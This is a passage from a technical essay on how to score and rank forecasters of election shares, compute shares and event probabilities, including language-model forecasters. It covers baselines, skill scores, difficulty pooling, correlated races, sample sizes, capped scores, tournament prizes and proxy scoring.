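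The versions also reached similar scores in different ways. Turtel and colleagues used a statistical model to split the improvement into three sources: less bias (a tendency to forecast too high or too low), more information (forecasts that follow the outcomes more closely) and less noise (random variation). The Brier-trained version gained most from information, while the log-trained version had the least noise. Someone who acts on a single forecast might therefore prefer the log-trained version. Someone who averages many forecasts from a model might prefer the Brier-trained one, since averaging reduces noise anyway.

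The small gaps in overall scores are less certain. Turtel and colleagues trained each version once, then repeated the log and Brier training with three random starting points. The overall gaps changed with the starting point, but the contrast between information and noise persisted. Average answer length also ranged from about 360 tokens (pieces of words) for the spherical reward to 2,700 for Beta(8,8), so the versions used different amounts of computing power.

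The study did not cover shares, where the choice of reward could matter more. In the running example, suppose a model could either correct all of forecast A's errors on the large parties or raise forecast B's figure for Party 4 from 0.5% to 1%, taking the difference from Party 3. Under squared error, correcting A improves the score by 0.0042 and adjusting B improves it by only 0.00025. Under relative entropy, the improvements are 0.0054 and 0.0092. A model does best on average under either score by reporting the mean, but with limited training it would probably learn more about large parties from squared error and more about small parties from relative entropy.

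## From scores to a ranking of forecasters

An evaluator can learn little about a forecaster from a squared error of 0.0042 on one election. The evaluator has to compare it with a simple method's score, and repeat the comparison over enough elections to rule out luck.

### Baselines for shares

In the running example, suppose the four parties got (40, 40, 16, 4)% at the last election and (42, 38, 14, 6)% at the one before, and that the final polls averaged (43, 37, 17, 3)%. As a baseline for forecasts A and B, the evaluator could use equal shares for every party, the last result, the poll average, or a trend that repeats the latest change and so predicts (38, 42, 18, 2)%. The usual way to compare a forecast with a baseline is the *skill score*, which is 1 minus the forecaster's score divided by the baseline's. A perfect forecast has a skill of 100%, one that matches the baseline has 0%, and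 a worse one has negative skill.

| Baseline | A, squared error | B, squared error | A, relative entropy | B, relative entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 96% | 99.6% | 98% | 95% |
| Trend | 57% | 95% | 56% | −9% |
| Last result | 28% | 92% | 60% | 2% |
| Poll average | −320% | 55% | −69% | −318% |

Both forecasts look almost perfect against equal shares, which are a weak baseline because nobody expected each party to get a quarter of the vote. Against the poll average, A has negative skill on both scores, so anyone who had the polls should have used them instead of A. Weather forecasters also have to choose a baseline. Mittermaier (2007), in *The impact of using persistence as a reference on forecast skill*, finds that a forecast that repeats the last value is harder to beat than a random one. *Mind the Baseline* tested ten baselines on forecasts of Covid and influenza. The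 proportion of influenza models that beat the baseline ranged from 10% to 93%, depending on the baseline.

Poll averages exist only for elections. For market shares and compute, the baseline is usually either the last value or a trend. A trend that adds the latest change again can push a shrinking part below zero (a party that fell from 6% to 2% would get −2%). Multiplying by the latest ratio again is safer, and gives that party 0.7% before rescaling. When there is hardly any history, equal shares are also worth reporting. They would have beaten Dean's forecast of how OpenAI splits its compute.

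A baseline for distribution forecasts also needs a sensible spread, which the copied energy mix in Katz and Maierhofer's comparison lacked. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* estimated the spread of its last-value baseline from the previous five observations. It later added two stronger baselines, a trend and exponential smoothing (an average that favours recent values), to provide simple but less naive comparisons. Adding them was sensible, but an evaluator who chooses baselines after seeing the scores can choose one that makes a forecaster look better.

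### What skill scores distort

Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, objects that a skill of 100% requires knowing the outcome in advance, so a forecaster with a skill of 40% may already be close to the best anyone could do. For log scores on densities, the perfect score is infinite, so the skill score is meaningless.

The second objection is that skill is biased in small samples. If a forecaster and the baseline have independent errors from the same bell curve, the expected skill on squared error after N questions is −2/(N − 2). After ten elections that is −25%, even though the two are equally good, and swapping which one is treated as the baseline would make the other look worse. The third objection is that dividing destroys the meaning of some scores. A log score that is lower by 0.69 per question means that the forecaster typically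 gave the outcome twice the probability that the baseline did, but a skill of 12% can't be interpreted this way. Wheatcroft prefers the plain difference between the two scores, which doesn't have the small-sample bias.

Dividing by the baseline's score on each question and then averaging the ratios also changes which forecast has the best expected score. Suppose the baseline gives a party 30%, and the party is equally likely to get 31% or 39%. The mean is 35%, but the expected ratio of squared errors is lowest for a forecast of 31.1%. The baseline misses by one point in the first case and nine in the second, so dividing by its squared error makes the first case count 81 times as much. Evaluators should average each forecaster's scores over many questions before dividing by the baseline's average.

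### Pooling questions of different difficulty

Raw averages give the most weight to the questions with the largest errors. If a national election and a by-election have the same expected shares but Dirichlet concentrations of 252 and 20, even a perfect forecaster's expected squared error is 12 times as large in the by-election. In an average over ten of each, the by-elections account for 92% of the total, so the national elections hardly affect the ranking. If errors resemble sampling noise, expected relative entropy also grows in proportion to K − 1, where K is the number of parts, so an election with ten parties counts three times as much as one with four. Mean absolute error, by contrast, shrinks when a table lists more tiny parties.

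*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes the same effect for probabilities. If 50 questions are about events with a 5% chance and 50 are about events with an even chance, a forecaster who predicts every outcome in the first group perfectly but says 50% for everything in the second averages 0.125 on the Brier score. A forecaster who says 5% for everything in the first group but cuts the Brier score on the second from 0.25 to 0.15 averages about 0.1 and ranks higher, since lower scores are better.

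In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) found that the mix of questions mattered more than the choice among four Claude models. The four had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192 on about 1,500 recent questions from the prediction market Polymarket. One of them, Opus 4.1, scored 0.123 on weather and 0.205 on sports. The same model could therefore score quite differently on two benchmarks with different proportions of weather and sports questions.

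The strictest remedy is to compare forecasters only within a question. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) does this for numeric questions, whose scores are in each question's own units. Ranking forecasters by their number of wins takes this further, but *WhatIf-Bench* (2026), a time-series benchmark, notes that such rankings ignore the size of the differences and change when someone adds or removes a model.

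Another remedy is the *geometric mean* of ratios to a baseline. Suppose a forecaster halves the baseline's error on one group of questions and doubles it on another. The ordinary average of 0.5 and 2 is 1.25, so the forecaster looks 25% worse than the baseline, but the baseline would also look 25% worse if the roles were swapped. The geometric mean is 1 both ways. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), which tests whether language models can predict the training runs of other models, uses the geometric mean so that one run with large errors can't dominate. *fev-bench* (2025), another time-series benchmark, adds that the choice of baseline no longer affects the ranking, because changing it multiplies every forecaster's result by the same factor.

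But a geometric mean averages logarithms, and the logarithm of an error falls without limit as the error approaches zero. If each ratio comes from a single question, one exact forecast gives a perfect total, however bad the others were. The forecaster in the earlier example should then report 31% or 39%, hoping to be exactly right, rather than 35%. *fev-bench* limits this effect by clipping every ratio to between 0.01 and 100, and by computing each ratio over a whole task with many forecasts. A geometric mean over elections would need similar precautions, such as computing one ratio for each country over several elections.

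Comparing each forecaster's score with others' scores on the same question avoids this. Metaculus's peer scores work this way, and so does the Alpha Score in *Foresight Arena*, which subtracts an agent's Brier score from that of the market price. A proper score stays proper after the subtraction because forecasters can't change the score they are compared with. An agent that copies the market gets zero. Paleka and colleagues recommend measuring this edge over the crowd because language models can often find the crowd's forecast in their training data or by searching. Otherwise, a model that copied the forecast would appear to match human performance.

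ForecastBench adjusts for question difficulty in two ways, according to *The copier line*. On its baseline board, it jointly estimates an effect for each forecaster and an effect for each question, so a question on which everyone did badly counts as hard. On its tournament board, where models can look up prices, it measures a market question's difficulty by the market's own Brier score.

Subtraction removes the difficulty that all forecasters share, but volatile elections still produce larger gaps and so count for more. To correct for this, the evaluator can divide each gap by a typical error from past elections of that kind. The score stays proper as long as the divisor is fixed before anyone forecasts. Dividing by the baseline's error on the question itself would not keep it proper.

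### When forecasters skip questions

Few forecasters answer every question, and some answer only easy ones. Suppose the baseline's error is 2 points on a national election and 10 on a by-election. Forecaster X answers both, with errors of 1.6 and 8. Forecaster Y answers only the first, with an error of 2. Y has the lower average error, 2 against X's 4.8, but on the one question both answered, Y only matched the baseline and X beat it.

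*Relative skill* corrects for this. For each pair of forecasters, the evaluator takes the questions that both answered and divides the first forecaster's average score on them by the second's. A forecaster's relative skill is the geometric mean of all its ratios, including the ratio of 1 with itself. Dividing every forecaster's relative skill by the baseline's sets the baseline to 1.

| | Ratio to baseline | Ratio to X | Ratio to Y | Geometric mean | Divided by baseline's |
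|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 1.25 | 1 | 1.08 | 1 |
| X | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.86 | 0.8 |
| Y | 1 | 1.25 | 1 | 1.08 | 1 |

MacArthur and colleagues use this method for the Variant Nowcast Hub, where two of the models covered only California. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (2022) points out that when nobody skips a question, the result is each forecaster's average score divided by the baseline's. It also finds that an ordinary mean of the pairwise ratios gives nearly the same results as a geometric mean.

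The method assumes that a forecaster's advantage would carry over to the questions they skipped. Y might be bad at forecasting by-elections, and the table would not show it. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) suggests including only forecasters who answered at least half of the questions, which guarantees that every pair has some questions in common.

### How much one election day can teach

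A forecast of eight parties' shares counts as one observation, because the errors sum to zero and whatever moved the largest party moved the others too. Treating the eight errors as eight independent tests would make any difference between forecasters look far more certain than it is.

Separate races on the same day are also linked, because polls tend to miss in the same direction everywhere. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, give a formula for the variance of a forecaster's measured accuracy after T elections with N races each:

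variance = σ²(1 − ρ)/(NT) + σ²ρ/T

Here σ² is the variance for a single race and ρ is the correlation between races in the same year. Adding races shrinks the first term but not the second. By this formula, N races are equivalent to N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones, which can never exceed 1/ρ.

In the 14 Senate races that Verasight studied, the polls' shared lean towards the Republicans accounted for about a third of their squared error. If forecasters' scores had a correlation of 0.3 between races, the 14 races would give as much information as about 2.9 independent ones, and 1,000 races would give as much as 3.3.

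Evaluators of language models have the same problem when many questions refer to one passage of text. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends *clustered* standard errors, which allow for correlation within each group. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. *evalci* (2026), a software library for such comparisons, resamples whole groups at random instead of single questions. Election forecasts should be grouped by election day. Both methods need a fair number of groups, so neither is reliable for a comparison based on two or three election days.

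### How many elections a comparison needs

The Diebold–Mariano statistic tests the average gap between two forecasters' scores on the same questions, so it is a *paired comparison*. Miller recommends pairing because questions that are hard for one forecaster are usually hard for the other, and subtracting one score from the other cancels that shared difficulty.

The number of questions required depends on the spread of the gaps (their standard deviation) compared with their mean:

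n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (spread/mean)²

The 1.96 is how many standard errors the average must be from zero to be significant at the 5% level. The 0.84 is the extra margin that gives an 80% chance (the *power*) of reaching significance when the difference is real. If the spread is five times the mean, the formula gives about 7.85 × 25, or 196 independent questions.

The spread of the gaps between two forecasters' scores is ordinarily as much as five times their mean. Suppose results in a two-party race typically land 3 points from the best possible forecast. One forecaster always gives that forecast, and a rival is always d points away from it. On squared error, the spread of the gaps is 6/d times their mean, which is five times when d is 1.2 points.

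| Rival's distance from the best forecast | Spread divided by mean | Independent elections needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 2 | 31 |
| 2 points | 3 | 71 |
| 1.2 points | 5 | 196 |
| 0.5 points | 12 | 1,130 |

We can therefore identify bad forecasters much sooner than mediocre ones. Jennings and Wlezien's archive of 351 general elections with polls goes back to the 1940s, so it grew by about five a year. At that rate, collecting 196 elections would take around 40 years. More countries have polls now, so elections would accumulate faster, but a forecasting contest rarely covers every country. Compute forecasts would take even longer to judge, because Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 provide a single composition of five developers' shares, and more frequent estimates would mostly repeat the same information.

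Comparing many forecasters takes more elections than comparing two. Ten forecasters make 45 pairs, and at the 5% level about two of those pairs would look different by luck alone. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% by 45, which raises the number of elections needed from 196 to about 420. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) compared five ways of organizing AI agents on 100 prediction-market questions, and no difference between pairs was statistically significant after this correction.

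Grimmer and colleagues apply the same reasoning to American presidential elections. They assumed that FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model was exactly right, simulated thousands of years of elections from it, and counted how many elections it took to distinguish that model from its rivals. With the Brier score for individual states, it took 14 to 22 elections, or 56 to 88 years, depending on the rival. FiveThirtyEight's 2016 forecast was the rival that took 14.

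They also list errors in forecasts of the two-party vote share from 2008 to 2020. Forecasts based on the economy and the president's record missed by 2.1, 1.3, 0.6 and 0.1 points, and forecasts based on polls missed by an average of about 0.3, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.4. The poll-based forecasts were closer by 0.2 points on average, but the yearly gaps have a standard deviation of 1.3 points. If we take these two numbers at face value, the sample-size formula gives about 370 elections, or nearly 1,500 years, to tell the two kinds of forecast apart. Four elections are too few to estimate either number well, so this is only a rough guide, but the two kinds are clearly too close to separate.

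Berry (2024) disagrees in *It Is Possible to Evaluate Presidential Forecasts in Less than Millennia*, arguing that several statistical methods can evaluate election forecasts in a reasonable time and that forecasts that have survived many elections are probably informative. The two positions are less opposed than they sound, because a few elections are enough to reject a forecaster who is regularly 6 points off but not to rank two forecasters who use the same polls.

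### One missed party in a long record

Averaging affects the families of scores very differently. Suppose the outcome is (45, 35, 18, 2)% in every election. A steady forecaster always submits forecast A, (40, 39, 19, 2)%. A careless forecaster usually submits (44, 36, 18, 2)%, which is much better, but once gives the smallest party 0.01% and the third party 19.99%. The last column shows how many elections, including the bad one, the careless forecaster must forecast before their average score is better than the steady forecaster's.

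| Score | Steady | Careless, usually | Careless, once | Elections needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 5 points | 1 point | 2 points | 1 |
| Squared error | 0.0042 | 0.0002 | 0.0008 | 1 |
| Dirichlet log score, concentration 200 | −7.85 | −8.85 | −1.11 | 8 |
| Relative entropy | 0.0054 | 0.0003 | 0.087 | 17 |
| Squared Aitchison distance | 0.028 | 0.0013 | 21.3 | about 800 |

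The energy score of a single composition behaves like the scores in the first two rows, since it measures distances in percentage points. The careless forecaster wins on those scores even in the bad election. Under squared Aitchison distance, however, one slip on a party with 2% of the vote outweighs more good forecasts than a forecaster could make in several lifetimes. The slip also widens the spread of the gaps, so the paired comparison needs more elections to detect a difference.

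Which behaviour is better depends on what caused the 0.01%. A forecaster who dismisses new parties has a real weakness, which percentage-point scores barely reflect. If the cause was a typing error or a rounding habit, a log-based ranking mostly reflects that error or habit.

### Caps, floors and prizes

Evaluators often deal with such accidents by capping the penalty, but a cap can make the score improper. Suppose the log score for a forecast of whether a small party will enter parliament is capped at 3. A forecaster who believes the chance is 10% has an expected penalty of 0.325 if they report it honestly. If they report zero, the penalty is 3 if the party gets in and 0 otherwise, so the expected penalty is only 0.300. Zero is the best report for any belief below about 13%, so the cap encourages the overconfidence that the log score is supposed to penalize.

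An announced floor, which counts any forecast below 0.1% as 0.1%, is safer here too. Someone who believes 10% still does best by reporting 10%. Only reports below the floor all get the same score, so the score remains proper, though not strictly proper. Under relative entropy, the same floor on shares would cut the careless forecaster's recovery time from 17 elections to 9.

Errors in the recorded outcomes also favour cautious forecasts. Paleka and colleagues show that *clamping*, which keeps probabilities away from 0% and 100%, can beat honest reports on the log score when some outcomes are recorded wrongly. They cite error rates of 1% to 5% for one set of questions that an AI search tool resolved.

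Prizes for finishing first do more damage than caps. Suppose ten forecasters follow the polls and submit nearly the same margins for 14 Senate races on one day, so each has about a 10% chance of winning. One of them then moves every margin four points towards the Democrats. If the polls' average error across the races is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 4 points, this forecaster beats the others on squared error whenever the polls underestimate the Democrats by more than two points on average, which happens 31% of the time. The change triples the forecaster's chance of the prize but adds 16 squared points to the expected squared error on every margin.

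Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who admitted structuring the answers to maximize the probability of winning, not the accuracy of each one. A language model might produce the same pattern unintentionally if it happens to be confident about an event that decides many questions. Even without this pattern, the top entry in a large field is likely to have been lucky. Among 20 equally skilled forecasters with independent scores, the leader will on average score about 1.9 standard errors better than the field's average. Paleka and colleagues suggest testing forecasters over several separate periods, so that one presidential election affects the questions in only one of them.

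### Scoring before the result

Since outcomes arrive slowly, some researchers score forecasts against other forecasts in the meantime. *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (2017) proposes replacing the outcome with a *proxy*, in particular an *extremized* average of other people's forecasts. Averages of probabilities tend to be too cautious because each forecaster has only part of the information. Extremizing corrects for this by moving the average away from 50%. For example, forecasts of 70%, 75% and 80% average to 75% on the log-odds scale, and multiplying the log-odds by 1.5 gives 84%.

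Himmelstein (2021) considers two simpler proxy scores for human forecasters. One is the squared distance from the crowd's forecast, and the other is the Brier score a forecaster should expect if the crowd's probabilities are right. The second equals the first plus a term that depends only on the crowd's forecast, so both scores rank forecasters identically when all the forecasters answer the same questions.

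Hege and Kutyniok (2026), in *Proxy Scoring Enables Benchmarking LLM Forecasters Without Waiting for Outcomes*, tested proxy scoring on existing forecasts by language models. Proxy scores correlated strongly with Brier scores from the real outcomes. They predicted later performance almost as well as Brier scores did and varied much less over time, as one would expect of scores that don't depend on the luck of each outcome. Combining the forecasts by plain mean or median could give poor results, while averaging their log-odds and then extremizing worked consistently.

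These tests concerned probabilities of events. Extremizing a forecast of vote shares would move it away from equal shares and so add votes to the large parties, but there is no general reason to expect forecasters to underestimate those parties. An evaluator would probably do better with a plain average of the forecasts.

More fundamentally, scoring against a proxy can't reward a forecaster for being right when the others are wrong. An average of similar models inherits the errors they share, so its errors don't cancel as those of an unbiased estimate do. In the Makerfield by-election, GPT 5.4-mini was the only one of the four models to pick the winner, but it would probably have come last if an evaluator had scored it against the average of the other three on the eve of the count.
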